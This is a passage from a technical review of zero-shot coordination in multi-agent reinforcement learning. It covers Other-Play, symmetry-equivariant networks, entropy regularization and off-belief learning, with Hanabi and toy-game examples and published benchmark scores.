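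When the gap is larger, swapping partners helps to separate the explanations. When Fukushima and Puphal paired a level-5 agent with a level-1 partner, the level-5 agent's failure rate on cards played immediately after a colour hint rose from 0.8 to 13.3 percent. The pair averaged 19.33 points, fewer than a level-1 agent scores with a copy of itself. This is strong evidence of a convention, because the level-5 agent was relying on a meaning that its usual partner gives to colour hints but a more literal partner does not.

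People's results also depended on their partners. In games with three rule-based programs, people chose cards with a similar literal risk, 38 to 41 percent. These cards failed 14.4 percent of the time with a program that chose hints to prompt a particular action from the person, and 34.4 percent of the time with one that mainly supplied missing information. People may have adapted to the more helpful program without sharing a convention with it.

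For pairs of people, shared conventions are a more likely explanation. The website's community publishes and teaches a system of Hanabi conventions, and even pairs with only one recorded game together had a gap of +22.1 percentage points. They had little time to develop their own habits, so they had probably learned the same conventions before they met.

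## Symmetry and the Other-Play method

Separately trained agents have no published conventions to rely on. Other-Play, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2020, therefore trains them to avoid conventions that depend on an arbitrary choice between interchangeable options. The designer must first specify which options are interchangeable.

### What counts as a symmetry

A symmetry of a Dec-POMDP is a relabelling φ of its states, actions and observations that leaves the game unchanged. The relabelling must be one-to-one, so that no two states, actions or observations get the same new label. In the definition that Forkel and colleagues use, it must also meet these conditions for all states s and s′ and all joint actions a:

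- the starting state φ(s) is as likely as s;
- P(φ(s′) | φ(s), φ(a)) = P(s′ | s, a), so relabelled actions have relabelled effects with the same probabilities;
- the reward for taking φ(a) in φ(s) and reaching φ(s′) equals the reward for taking a in s and reaching s′;
- what the agents observe in φ(s) is the relabelled version of what they observe in s;
- the legal actions in φ(s) are the relabelled legal actions of s.

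In Hanabi, permuting the five colours meets these conditions. If red and blue are swapped in the deck, on the stacks and in the hints, every game runs as before, because each colour has the same cards. Permuting the ranks would change the game. There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 colour permutations, counting the one that changes nothing.

A symmetry also turns one policy into another:

φ(π)(φ(a) | φ(τ)) = π(a | τ)

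Suppose π plays its newest card after a red hint and discards its oldest after a blue one. If φ swaps red and blue, φ(π) plays after a blue hint and discards after a red one.

A policy is symmetry-equivariant if φ(π) = π for every symmetry φ. Hinting the colour of whichever card is playable is equivariant, because the hint changes with the card's colour, but using red hints for one purpose and blue hints for another is not. In the lever game, an equivariant policy must pull each of the nine 1-point levers with the same probability.

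### Training with a relabelled partner

Self-play maximises J(π¹, π²). Other-Play instead maximises the average return when a random symmetry relabels the partner's policy:

J_OP(π) = E[J(π¹, φ(π²))]

where φ is equally likely to be any symmetry in the set Φ of all symmetries.

In the lever game, a symmetry can rearrange the nine 1-point levers in any way but must leave the 0.9-point lever where it is. If the policy is always to pull lever 4, the relabelled partner is equally likely to pull any of the nine, and the pair earns 1/9 on average, like strangers from self-play. If the policy is always to pull the 0.9-point lever, relabelling changes nothing and the pair earns 0.9. For a policy that pulls the 0.9-point lever with probability q, the objective is

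J_OP = 0.9q² + (1 − q)²/9

This is highest at q = 1, but a learner that improves in small steps could end up at a second, much lower peak at q = 0. The 0.9-point lever pays more than another lever only if the partner pulls it in over 11 percent of games, and a partner who chooses uniformly at random pulls it in 10 percent. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the Other-Play agents still settled on the 0.9-point lever, both with their own partners and with strangers.

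The same calculation rules out the light signal in the cat-and-dog game. A pair that uses the light earns 10 when both players read it the same way and loses 10 when one of them has "on" and "off" swapped, for an average of 0. Removing the barrier earns 5 regardless of the labels, so it scores higher under Other-Play.

In Other-Play, the training program draws a separate random relabelling for each agent at the start of every game. Suppose Bob holds a playable blue card, and Alice's relabelling turns blue into green. Her network receives a green card as input and outputs the hint "green". The program translates this back into "blue", carries out the hint, and passes it to Bob through his own relabelling, perhaps as "red". A code in which only green means "play your newest card" therefore brings little reward, because Bob's network receives the hint as each of the five colours equally often.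 Each relabelling lasts for the whole game, so Bob can still match a "red" hint to the "red" stack. A designer can add the relabelling to most self-play methods without changing anything else about training.

### Why the objective suits designers without shared labels

Hu and colleagues proved that the Other-Play return of a policy equals the return of two players who each choose a relabelling of it at random and independently. The proof uses two facts. Relabelling both players in the same way leaves their return unchanged, so J(π¹, π²) = J(φ(π¹), φ(π²)). And combining one fixed symmetry with every symmetry in turn produces each symmetry exactly once. Averaging over two independent random symmetries φ₁ and φ₂ then gives

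J_OP(π) = E[J(π¹, φ₂(π²))]
= E[J(φ₁(π¹), φ₁φ₂(π²))]
= E[J(φ₁(π¹), φ₂(π²))]

The first fact justifies the second line. The second fact justifies the third, because φ₁φ₂ is just as random as φ₂, whatever φ₁ is.

Two designers may agree on a training method but not on labels. One designer's lever 4 may be the other's lever 7, so each designer in effect enters a random relabelling of whatever policy the method produces. Other-Play looks for the policy whose random relabellings do best together, which is the best result the designers can hope for. Hu and colleagues concluded that if one designer uses Other-Play, the other can do no better than to use it too, and that no other shared method would give the pair a higher score. Their argument assumes that both designers' training runs arrive at the same best policy, up to relabelling.

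### The Hanabi results of 2020

Hu and colleagues repeated their Hanabi experiment after adding Other-Play to SAD, both with and without the auxiliary task of predicting whether cards are playable. The table shows the results alongside those for self-play.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
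| SAD with auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

Other-Play raised cross-play scores a lot while barely lowering self-play scores. But the auxiliary task alone did slightly better than Other-Play alone, so something besides colour symmetry also made agents incompatible. Compatibility depended on network design too. Other-Play agents with the simplest design played together almost perfectly, while those with larger networks developed different strategies.

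The researchers also recruited 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with an Other-Play agent trained with both additions and one with a published self-play agent, in random order and without being told anything about either. Two different people played each deck, one with each agent. People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and lost all their lives in 45 percent of games, compared with 9.15 points and 85 percent with the self-play agent. Teams that lost all their lives kept their points, unlike in the tests between agents. The Other-Play agent did better on 15 decks, worse on 3 and equally well on 2.

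A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but the two agents had different training setups, so the test does not show how much of it came from Other-Play. Hu and colleagues also mention an earlier hand-written agent, designed for play with people, that averaged around 15.0.

Other-Play did not remove every secret code. One agent used all colour hints to mean "play your fifth card". Permuting the colours does not affect this rule, because a hint about one colour just becomes a hint about another. A different run could just as well settle on the fourth card, and Other-Play would not score that choice lower.

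### Repeat or switch

Treutlein and colleagues showed that the same problem can arise in a much smaller game, the two-stage lever game. In each of two rounds, two players each pull one of two levers. They gain 1 when they match and lose 1 when they do not. After the first round, each sees what the other did.

Nothing distinguishes the levers in the first round, so the players choose at random and match half the time. If they fail to match, they have to choose at random again. One player could repeat and the other switch, but nothing distinguishes the players either, and Treutlein and colleagues count swapping them as a symmetry. If the players do match, the levers are no longer alike, since both players have pulled one of them and neither has pulled the other. They can now repeat their choice or switch to the other lever. With either rule, the expected total is

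½ (1 + 1) + ½ (−1 + 0) = ½

This is the best possible value of the Other-Play objective. But if one player repeats after a match and the other switches, they are certain to miss each other in the second round:

½ (1 − 1) + ½ (−1 + 0) = −½

So the players face the driving game again, with "repeat" and "switch" in place of left and right. Relabelling the levers cannot help, because it applies to the whole game and doesn't change which lever both players pulled.

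Treutlein and colleagues trained 320 policies with Other-Play, and all came close to the best value of the objective. The policies split 51 to 49 percent between the two rules, and their average cross-play return was −0.03.

The tie occurs only when there are exactly two levers. With ten levers, players who have matched could switch to any of nine others, so repeating is the only rule that guarantees a second match.

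Ties can also involve the players' roles. In a second game, an extra task for the first player makes the two players distinguishable. Other-Play therefore learns to have one player switch and the other repeat after a mismatch, but the choice of which player switches is arbitrary. The 320 runs produced four incompatible kinds of policy, and the average cross-play return was 0.90, although each policy's own return was close to the maximum of 2.

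### The label-free coordination game

To make the objection precise, Treutlein and colleagues gave an exact form to the problem that Other-Play was meant to solve. In their label-free coordination game, the players are the designers, and a strategy is a learning algorithm:

1. Each designer receives a copy of the same Dec-POMDP with randomly chosen labels.
2. Each runs a learning algorithm on that copy and obtains a joint policy.
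3. Each keeps the policy for one seat and discards the rest.
4. The kept policies, translated back to common labels, play together, and their return is every designer's payoff.

The label-free coordination problem is to find the one algorithm that all designers should use. Treutlein and colleagues proved that an algorithm that learns "repeat" in some runs and "switch" in others can maximise the Other-Play objective in every run without solving this problem.

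The repair adds a tie-break. Each designer trains several policies with Other-Play, gives each a number that does not depend on labels, and keeps the policy with the highest number. To compute these numbers, the designer first relabels the levers in each game's history by order of appearance, so the first lever anyone pulls becomes 0 and the next new one becomes 1. The history becomes 0, 0, 0, 0 if both players pull one lever for two rounds, and 0, 0, 1, 1 if they both switch to the same new lever in the second round. A neural network with fixed random weights, the same for all designers, turns each history into a number, and the policy's number is the average over many games.

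With two candidate policies per designer, the average cross-play return in the two-stage game rose from −0.03 to 0.14, but about a quarter of designers would still have had only candidates that follow the lower-ranked rule. With eight candidates, the average return reached the optimum of 0.50. Treutlein and colleagues also proved that Other-Play with a suitable tie-break solves the label-free coordination problem in general.

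Treutlein and colleagues did not regard this as a success. The random network ranks the policies arbitrarily, and the designers have to agree on it beforehand, although zero-shot coordination is supposed to work without such agreement. The network also doesn't favor sensible rules. They consider repeating a successful choice the more reasonable rule, but only 4 of the 20 random networks they tried ranked it higher. In the game with distinguishable players, they would prefer that both players choose at random after a mismatch, but no optimal solution to the formal problem does this, because it lowers the return.

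They concluded that the formal problem does not capture the aim of zero-shot coordination. They proposed that designers should be able to agree on high-level ideas but not on seeds, settings or code, and acknowledged that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague. Later tests with independently varied implementations are a partial attempt to meet this standard.

A different notion of symmetry might avoid the ties, but the best-known alternative, from the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, allows too many relabellings. It represents a game in a form where the levers can be relabelled separately in every situation. Players then can't refer to "the lever we both pulled" in the second round, so even in the ten-lever game they would choose at random twice.

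### Games in which no option stands out

Other-Play can also fail without any tie, because it stops agents from choosing an option for arbitrary reasons but gives them no better way to choose. In the card-matching game from *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, two players must pick the same card from five interchangeable ones. Agents trained with Other-Play matched only at the rate expected by chance, even with their own training partners.

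The paper's remedy, MATE, gives each agent a map of its partner's attention, meaning the parts of the scene that the partner's network weighted most heavily a moment earlier. An extra training signal rewards the two agents for focusing on the same card. Over seven steps their attention converges on one card, which they then pick. Agents matched in 87 percent of games with their training partners and 82 percent with partners they had not trained with. Without Other-Play, they matched perfectly with their training partners but only at chance with new ones. So the agents needed both the relabelling and something in the game itself to coordinate on.

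### Building symmetry into the network

Other-Play requires a list of the game's symmetries. Hanabi's are obvious, but finding them in general is as hard as deciding whether two networks of points and lines are the same apart from their labels, a problem with no known fast method for every case. A list can also be incomplete without anyone noticing. In one OvercookedV2 kitchen, Other-Play agents trained with randomly relabelled ingredients scored 47 in cross-play in the original tests. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play* reports a score of 116.8 when each agent's view is centred on the agent instead of placed on a fixed map. With the fixed map, agents had also formed conventions about positions, which relabelling ingredients does not prevent.

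Even with a complete list, Other-Play only encourages equivariance, and a network may learn it imperfectly. Muglich, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2022), in *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination*, therefore built it into the network. Given a network ψ and a set G of symmetries, they use

S(ψ)(x) = (1/|G|) Σ g⁻¹ ψ(g x)

where the sum runs over every g in G. The procedure runs the network on every relabelled version of the situation x, translates each output back, and averages them. If G is closed, meaning that combining two of its symmetries gives another one in G, the result is exactly equivariant under G, because relabelling the situation only changes the order of the terms. A network that is already equivariant stays as it is.

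Using all 120 colour permutations would have taken a lot of computation, so the researchers used two smaller sets. One contains the five permutations that shift the colours around a circle, and the other adds the five that also reverse their order. Agents trained and averaged with these sets had cross-play scores of 15.45 and 16.08, against 15.32 for the original Other-Play agents. The first difference is well within the measurement error, and the second is about as large as its standard error. The share of games in which teams lost all their lives changed more, falling from 30.8 to 19.7 percent with the larger set.

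The averaging also works on agents that have finished training. These are cross-play scores before and after averaging over ten permutations:

| Agents | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 2.52 | 3.61 |
| Independent Q-learning | 10.53 | 13.62 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 15.32 | 16.48 |
| Off-belief learning | 23.77 | 23.89 |

Averaging would have left fully equivariant agents unchanged, so the gain for Other-Play agents shows that they were not fully equivariant. Treutlein and colleagues suggested that the gap of more than 8 points between Other-Play's self-play and cross-play scores might come from ties in the objective instead of imperfect training. Imperfect training did contribute, but correcting it for ten permutations recovered only about one point.

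The small gain for SAD agents shows a limit of equivariance. If a policy acts very differently under each relabelling, the average of its outputs is close to random play, which is perfectly equivariant but coordinates poorly.

### Learning which relabellings matter

Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Return Symmetries*, dropped the requirement that a relabelling leave the game unchanged. An expected return symmetry only has to turn every policy that is optimal in self-play into another optimal one. The definition covers policies that keep some randomness and choose actions with higher expected returns more often, so a relabelling must also make sense in situations that perfect play would never reach. In one small example, matching on one action gives a reward of 1 immediately, while matching on the other gives the same reward one step later. Swapping the actions changes how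 the game unfolds, so it is not an ordinary symmetry, but it turns one optimal convention into the other.

Every ordinary symmetry is also an expected return symmetry, so training with the larger set prepares an agent for more kinds of partner. If the set contains only the relabelling that changes nothing, Other-Play is the same as self-play. But the set should not be too large. If it included every possible way of exchanging policies, the agent would in effect learn to play with a partner that acts at random.

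Because the definition refers only to returns, agents can learn these symmetries from play. In Hanabi, each agent in the experiment did so independently:

1. It trained six self-play policies and then froze them.
2. For each of 64 randomly chosen swaps of two actions, it trained a network to relabel observations so that the frozen policies, relabelled in this way, still scored well.
3. It kept the 11 relabellings that best preserved the score.
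4. It trained five policies by Other-Play with these relabellings and entered the best one in cross-play.

These are the results for populations of five agents:

| Training method | Self-play | Mean cross-play | Median cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 24.04 | 4.02 | 0.12 |
| IPPO with Other-Play, 120 colour permutations | 23.81 | 8.61 | 8.14 |
| IPPO with Other-Play, 11 learned relabellings | 23.74 | 21.64 | 22.03 |

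Eleven approximate relabellings worked far better than all the colour permutations together. A learned relabelling can swap actions that differ in more than colour, which may be why it also discourages codes like "any colour hint means play your fifth card". The colour permutations helped IPPO much less than they had helped SAD in 2020, so the value of Other-Play depends heavily on the learning method it is used with.

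The result in OvercookedV2 is much weaker. Learned relabellings raised the cross-play score from 6.74 to 15.8, but the self-play score fell from 162 to 28. The gap between the two scores narrowed mainly because the agents became much worse at the task.

The method does not resolve Treutlein and colleagues' tie either. Muglich and colleagues found that with two levers, "repeat" and "switch" remain incompatible, because none of the relabellings they allow turns one into the other. In a three-lever version of the game, which has a single best policy, all five agents recovered exactly the six permutations of the levers. The learned symmetries also depend on which policies an agent starts from, and in the larger games the search is sensitive to its initial weights. In Hanabi, finding each relabelling took 2.25 billion game steps. IPPO with a high entropy coefficient, which needs no list of symmetries,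 scored higher in Hanabi cross-play in Forkel and colleagues' tests.

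## Entropy regularization: when a standard method finds compatible policies

Forkel and colleagues changed only one setting of plain IPPO, the entropy coefficient, which sets the weight of an entropy bonus in training. Entropy measures how random an agent's next choice is:

H = −Σ π(a | τ) log π(a | τ)

where the sum runs over the legal actions. It is zero if the agent always takes the same action and highest if all actions are equally likely. With an entropy bonus, training changes the policy in the direction

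∇J + α E[Σ γᵗ ∇H]

where ∇ stands for the direction of steepest increase, α is the entropy coefficient, and E averages over the histories that the agents encounter. The first term makes rewarding actions more likely. The second pulls every choice back towards equal probabilities.

If an agent can set its probabilities separately for every history, the two pulls balance when

π(a | τ) is proportional to exp(Q(a | τ) / α)

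where Q is the average reward that follows action a, given how the partner plays. An action worth α more than another is then about 2.7 times as likely. What counts as a high coefficient therefore depends on the size of the rewards.

### How two peaks become one

The three-action game that Forkel and colleagues use to compare methods also shows what a higher coefficient does. Both players receive these payoffs:

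| | Second player: 1 | Second player: 2 | Second player: 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player: 1 | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| First player: 2 | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| First player: 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Agents that settle on 1 clash with agents that settle on 2, while 3 is safe with anyone.

Suppose both players follow the same policy. Let s be the probability of choosing either 1 or 2, and d the difference between the probabilities of 1 and 2. The team's average return is

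1 − s² + 2d²

Any tilt towards 1 or 2 raises the return by 2d², so training without an entropy bonus keeps increasing the tilt. But a tilt also makes the players less random, which lowers the bonus by about αd²/s when the tilt is small. A small tilt therefore increases the return plus the bonus only if α is below 2s.

At α = 1.0, players who treat 1 and 2 alike choose one or the other with total probability s = 0.54. Since 2s = 1.08 is greater than α, favoring one of them raises the regularized objective, which therefore has two separate peaks. At α = 1.2, s is 0.56 and 2s is 1.11, which is less than α, so favoring one lowers the objective and only one peak remains. The change happens at about α = 1.1. Forkel and colleagues trained five seeds at each of six coefficients from 0.4 to 1.4, and somewhere between 1.0 and 1.2 the trained policies stopped favoring 1 or 2 and became fully compatible.

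The policy at α = 1.2 is still rather random. Each player chooses action 3 in 44 percent of games and actions 1 and 2 in 28 percent each, for an average return of 0.69. Forkel and colleagues therefore apply greedification after training, which makes the agent always take its most probable action, here action 3. The return rises to 1, the best that any policy without an arbitrary choice can achieve.

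### What the theorem guarantees

Forkel and colleagues proved that every Dec-POMDP has a finite threshold of this kind. Their theorem assumes a tabular softmax policy, which stores one adjustable number θ for each action in each history and makes the action's probability proportional to exp(θ). It also assumes that training follows the exact direction above in infinitely small steps. Under these assumptions, training with any α above the threshold reaches the same joint policy from every starting point, and this joint policy is symmetry-equivariant. Separate runs therefore learn identical policies, so cross-play equals self-play.

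The proof starts from the case where only entropy matters. Training then has a single resting point, the uniformly random policy, and returns there after any small disturbance. Dividing the training direction by the entropy coefficient α shows that a high α is equivalent to adding a weak pull from the rewards to this case. By the implicit function theorem, a weak enough pull moves the resting point slightly without creating a second one nearby.

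There can't be another resting point far away either, because the entropy pull on a number θ grows with the size of θ while the pull from the rewards has a fixed limit, so extreme values always shrink. Relabelling a resting point by a symmetry of the game must also give a resting point. Since there is only one, the relabelling leaves it unchanged, which is the definition of equivariance.

The theorem does not specify how high the threshold is or guarantee that the resulting policy plays well, since even a uniformly random policy is equivariant. It also does not cover neural networks that learn from sampled games. An earlier version of the paper claimed convergence for finite steps with noisy but unbiased estimates, which would have come closer to practice. Forkel and colleagues later found a mistake in the proof of this claim and have not repaired it, though they still conjecture that the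 claim is true.

The guarantee also depends on how training applies the entropy bonus. In PPO, the bonus affects only the current choice. The related maximum-entropy reinforcement learning approach treats entropy as a reward, so an action also gets credit for the randomness it allows later. Forkel and colleagues constructed a game in which this objective has two incompatible maxima no matter how large α is.

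A game without any rewards shows how that can happen. Two players each go left or right. If they match, they enter a room where each has ten actions, and otherwise the game ends. Under the maximum-entropy objective, matching is valuable because it allows more randomness afterwards, and this value grows in proportion to α. There are two optimal joint policies, one favoring each side, and in both of them each player chooses the favored side about 99 percent of the time at any α. With PPO's entropy bonus, the players would choose left and right equally often.

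### The Hanabi scores

In two-player Hanabi, Forkel and colleagues tried ten entropy coefficients from 0.01 to 0.10, and 0.05 gave the highest cross-play score for their main network. The table shows greedified self-play scores followed by cross-play scores. The last column covers a public-private network, which has separate streams for what all players know and for the hands only some players see.

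| Players | IPPO, 0.01 | IPPO, high coefficient | Same, public-private network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 / 15.45 | 24.48 / 24.45 | 24.49 / 24.46 |
| 3 | 24.76 / 3.57 | 24.48 / 24.28 | 24.66 / 24.55 |
| 4 | 24.59 / 0.31 | 24.34 / 24.10 | 24.55 / 24.30 |
| 5 | 24.09 / 0.32 | 23.32 / 21.27 | 23.73 / 23.59 |

The high coefficient is 0.05 for two to four players and 0.08 for five. In an earlier version of the paper, MAPPO with the public-private network scored almost the same with two and three players.

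The best published two-player cross-play score had been 24.30, from a specialised method based on off-belief learning. The improvement of 0.15 points is small but several times the standard error. With three players, the published record was 23.02, but Forkel and colleagues' own version of off-belief learning reached 24.47, which beats IPPO with the ordinary network and trails only the public-private network. They did not run off-belief learning with four or five players. A two-player IPPO run took over 40 hours on one graphics processor, compared with more than 240 for off-belief learning.

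The low-coefficient result for two players is uncertain because another table in the same paper gives IPPO a cross-play score of 22.78 at 0.01, instead of 15.45, with the same listed settings. The paper does not explain the difference. Raising the coefficient gained nine points if the 15.45 score is right, but fewer than two if 22.78 is. With three to five players, the gain is at least 20 points.

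### A second setting that matters

PPO judges an action partly by the rewards that followed and partly by the predictions of a learned critic. A setting called λ controls the mix. At λ = 0, PPO relies on the critic from the next step on, and at λ = 1 it uses the actual rewards to the end of the game. If the critic happens to overrate hints about red, it can push the agents towards an arbitrary code even when the entropy coefficient is high. These are the two-player cross-play scores:

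| Entropy coefficient | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.8 | λ = 0.9 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5.58 | 14.36 | 22.78 | 22.59 | 23.14 |
| 0.05 | 7.94 | 16.18 | 24.48 | 24.23 | 14.96 |
| 0.10 | 22.13 | 24.32 | 24.13 | 14.99 | 10.07 |

A coefficient of 0.05 works well only with λ at 0.9 or 0.95. At λ = 0.8, cross-play is about as poor as with the low coefficient. At λ = 1, self-play also falls, to 14.96, so the agents are compatible but play badly. In the top row, the agents become nearly compatible without a high coefficient. At λ = 1, their self-play score is 23.52, only 0.38 above cross-play. Several of these averages have standard errors of six points or more, because some of the four runs in a setting were compatible and others were not. The broad pattern still suggests that entropy alone does not decide the outcome.

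The network also affects whether policies are compatible. Forkel and colleagues found that agents without memory were more likely to form arbitrary conventions. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* attributes the compatibility of its self-play agents to how they represent the game.

### Which premise fails

The three-player runs with an entropy coefficient of 0.01 show that Hanabi still has excellent policies that are incompatible with each other. With a high coefficient, however, different seeds arrive at compatible policies. This contradicts another premise of the usual account of why separately trained agents fail to coordinate, that the convention they learn depends on chance in training.

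The entropy bonus changes the training objective, so self-play no longer optimizes only for the highest score with its own partner. At the high entropy coefficient, self-play scores were slightly lower for every number of players, by 0.02 to 0.36 points with the public-private network.

The agents still use conventions. Agents that take hints literally score around 21 with two players, so agents that average 24.45 almost certainly infer more from hints than the rules guarantee. They apparently learn the same interpretation in every run, but a person or a partner trained by a different method may interpret hints differently.

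### When the threshold is too high

The cat-and-dog game shows how the recipe can fail. Forkel and colleagues keep the payoffs for guessing but let either player earn 1 by bailing out, and they vary the penalty for revealing the pet. The best equivariant policy is still for Alice to reveal the pet and Bob to name it. If the penalty is 3, this policy earns 10 − 3 = 7, and training with a high entropy coefficient can find it. If the penalty is 8, the policy earns 2, which still beats bailing out, but training does not find it.

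The balance formula explains the difference. The two light codes disappear once α exceeds about 8, whatever revealing costs. At α = 9, when Bob sees the pet, he names it correctly 68 percent of the time, bails out 25 percent of the time and names the wrong pet 7 percent of the time. This gives an average reward of 6.3 before the cost of revealing. With a cost of 3, revealing is worth 3.3 to Alice, more than any other action. Greedification then also removes Bob's mistakes, and the pair earns the full 7.

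At a cost of 8, revealing is worth −1.7, because Bob often fails to use the information. Alice prefers to bail out, and after greedification she always does. Revealing would become her preferred action only with α below about 4, but at that level the light codes return and separate runs can adopt opposite ones. So no coefficient both prevents the arbitrary codes and leads Alice to reveal. Averaging learners make a similar mistake in the climbing game, where they too avoid an action that is worthwhile only if their partner plays well.

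Forkel and colleagues give an even simpler example of failure. Two players earn 3 for matching on action 1 or on action 2, 2 for matching on action 3, and 0 otherwise. Against a nearly random partner, actions 1 and 2 look equally good and action 3 looks worse. If actions 1 and 2 are exactly tied after greedification, the average return is 1.5, while agents that always chose 3 would earn 2. But two probabilities are almost never exactly equal, so each agent would commit to 1 or 2 because of tiny differences left over from training, and the gap between self-play and cross-play would reappear.

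The very high entropy coefficient that made Yokai agents compatible had a similar drawback, and greedification did not fix their play. A moderate increase can still help in Yokai. Wolski and colleagues got better results from Other-Play with a coefficient of 0.05 than with 0.01 for all three types of network they tried.

### Tests in other games

Forkel and colleagues also raised the entropy coefficient in Overcooked, where the earlier work they knew of had used at most 0.1 and sometimes as little as 0.005. Cross-play scores of greedified agents could still improve at values up to 0.50. In the Cramped Room layout, cross-play scores approached self-play scores as the coefficient rose, though one earlier test with ordinary settings had found hardly any gap between the two there.

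*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), from a separate group, reports related results with five seeds per setting. In Hanabi with three or four colours, an entropy coefficient of 0.05 gave significantly higher cross-play than 0.01. In the Overcooked kitchens Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, cross-play stayed very low at both values. Since 0.05 is a tenth of the highest value Forkel and colleagues tried in Overcooked, it may have been too low for these kitchens.

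*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, which shares two authors with the original paper, tested high-entropy IPPO in three more games. In the card-matching game, cross-play scores stayed at chance even with entropy coefficients up to 100,000. In Level-Based Foraging, two agents have 50 steps to collect eight apples, and each apple requires both agents. A higher coefficient improved both self-play and cross-play scores. The scores were close at several coefficient values, but self-play was always higher.

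In an OvercookedV2 kitchen where one cook has to infer the recipe from the other's behaviour, ordinary IPPO scored 168 in self-play and 104 in cross-play. The entropy coefficient with the best self-play score raised these to 209 and 121, which still left a large gap. The best cross-play score at any coefficient was 125, with a standard error of 14. MATE, the paper's own method, scored 132 in cross-play, a lead well within that error.

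Many researchers still use low entropy coefficients. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) sets the coefficient to 0.001 when comparing ten IPPO agents with ten agents trained by its own method, in a small version of Hanabi with three colours and three ranks. IPPO might do better there with a higher coefficient, so a low cross-play score for it is weak evidence that the task needs a specialised method.

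## Grounded policies and levels of reasoning about a partner

Training with a high entropy coefficient or with Other-Play can make a policy respect every symmetry of a game, but its hints may still have a secret meaning. For example, any colour hint might mean "play your fifth card".

A player with a grounded policy avoids such codes by inferring from a partner's action only what the rules of the game guarantee. After a "green" hint, the player knows which cards are green and infers nothing about whether to play them. A grounded player can still break the symmetry between colours, for example by always hinting red before blue when both are equally useful, but this habit can't mislead a partner who takes hints literally.

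In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu and colleagues make the idea exact with what they call the grounded belief. If h is a possible full history of the game, including the hidden cards, and oₜ is what the player observed at step t, the player assigns h the probability

B(h) = P(h) Π P(oₜ | h) / Σ P(h′) Π P(oₜ | h′)

The products run over all steps so far and the sum over all possible histories. The formula is Bayes' rule without the factor for how likely the partner was to choose each action. An optimal grounded policy takes the action with the highest expected return under this belief, assuming everyone continues with the same policy. Grounded players still give hints, because a partner who learns that a card is green can use that fact.

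### Off-belief learning

Giving self-play agents the grounded belief as an extra input would not make them grounded, because they could still develop conventions on top of it. Off-belief learning changes the training assumptions instead. It takes a fixed base policy π₀ and trains a new policy π₁ as if two things were true:

- everyone has followed π₀ until now;
- everyone will follow π₁ from now on.

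An agent with history τⁱ then values an action a at

Q(a | τⁱ) = Σ B₀(τ | τⁱ) [R(s, a) + Σ P(τ′ | τ, a) V₁(τ′)]

B₀(τ | τⁱ) is the probability that the full history is τ if π₀ produced the past. R(s, a) is the immediate reward in the current state s, and V₁(τ′) is the return after the next history τ′ if everyone plays π₁. The new policy takes each action with probability proportional to exp(Q / T), where T is a small positive temperature.

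If π₀ acts at random and ignores private information, the probability of each action doesn't depend on the hidden cards. These probabilities therefore cancel out of Bayes' rule, and B₀ is the grounded belief. As T approaches 0, π₁ then becomes an optimal grounded policy.

In the cat-and-dog game, we can work out π₁ by starting with Bob, who moves last:

1. If Bob sees the pet, he names it and gains 10.
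2. If Bob sees only the bulb, he assumes that Alice set it at random. The bulb then tells him nothing, so he bails out for 0.5.
3. Alice expects Bob to act this way. Using the light therefore earns her 0.5, bailing out earns 1, and removing the barrier earns −5 + 10 = 5. She removes the barrier.

In ten runs, Hu and colleagues' agents did this and scored 5 both with their own partners and with strangers. Self-play agents scored 10 or −10 with strangers, depending on whether their light codes matched.

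The same backward reasoning shows why a given base policy and temperature lead to a unique result. In self-play, Bob's interpretation of the light depends on Alice's policy, and her policy depends on his interpretation, so either code can be stable once both use it. In off-belief learning, Bob's interpretation depends only on the fixed base policy π₀. This determines his choice, which in turn determines Alice's, and in a longer game the argument continues back to the first move. The result is unique even when actions tie exactly, because the formula gives tied actions equal probability.

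This argument requires that only one agent acts at a time. In the driving game, both drivers choose at once and the game then ends, so there is no past to reinterpret and off-belief learning is the same as self-play. Hu and colleagues suggest putting simultaneous choices in an artificial order and hiding the first choice from the second player. The second driver then assumes that the first chose at random, finds left and right equally good, and also chooses at random. This makes the policy unique, but the drivers collide half the time.

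Results are no better in the lever game. Both players end up picking at random among the nine 1-point levers because the second player assumes a random partner. They average 0.11 points, compared with 0.9 for Other-Play.

### Adding conventions one level at a time

Once trained, π₁ can serve as the base policy for π₂, and so on. A level-2 agent interprets its partner's actions as those of a grounded player, who shares useful facts and avoids bad moves. If the partner passes up an action that looks good, the agent infers that the partner knows a reason against it.

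Hu and colleagues proved that each level scores at most t_max T / e lower than the level below it, where t_max is the maximum length of the game, T is the temperature, and e is about 2.718. This bound shrinks to zero as T does. If repeating the procedure eventually stops changing the policy, that policy is an equilibrium to within the same margin.

Hanabi has too many possible hands for exact calculation, so training relies on a belief model, a neural network that learns from games played by π₀ to predict a player's own hand one card at a time. On each turn of a training game, the program samples a hand from this model, simulates the agent's action and the partner's reply under the current π₁ in a game with that hand, and uses the simulated rewards to update the action's value.

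Hu and colleagues trained five seeds per level and also tested the agents with partners from outside the method. One such partner, trained with Other-Play, mostly hints a card's rank to say that it is playable, while another uses colour. A third is a human proxy, an agent trained to imitate recorded human play, here from 240,954 games on a public website. These are the two-player scores:

| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play | With rank-hinting agent | With colour-hinting agent | With human proxy |
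|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| Level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| Level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 18.74 | 16.03 |
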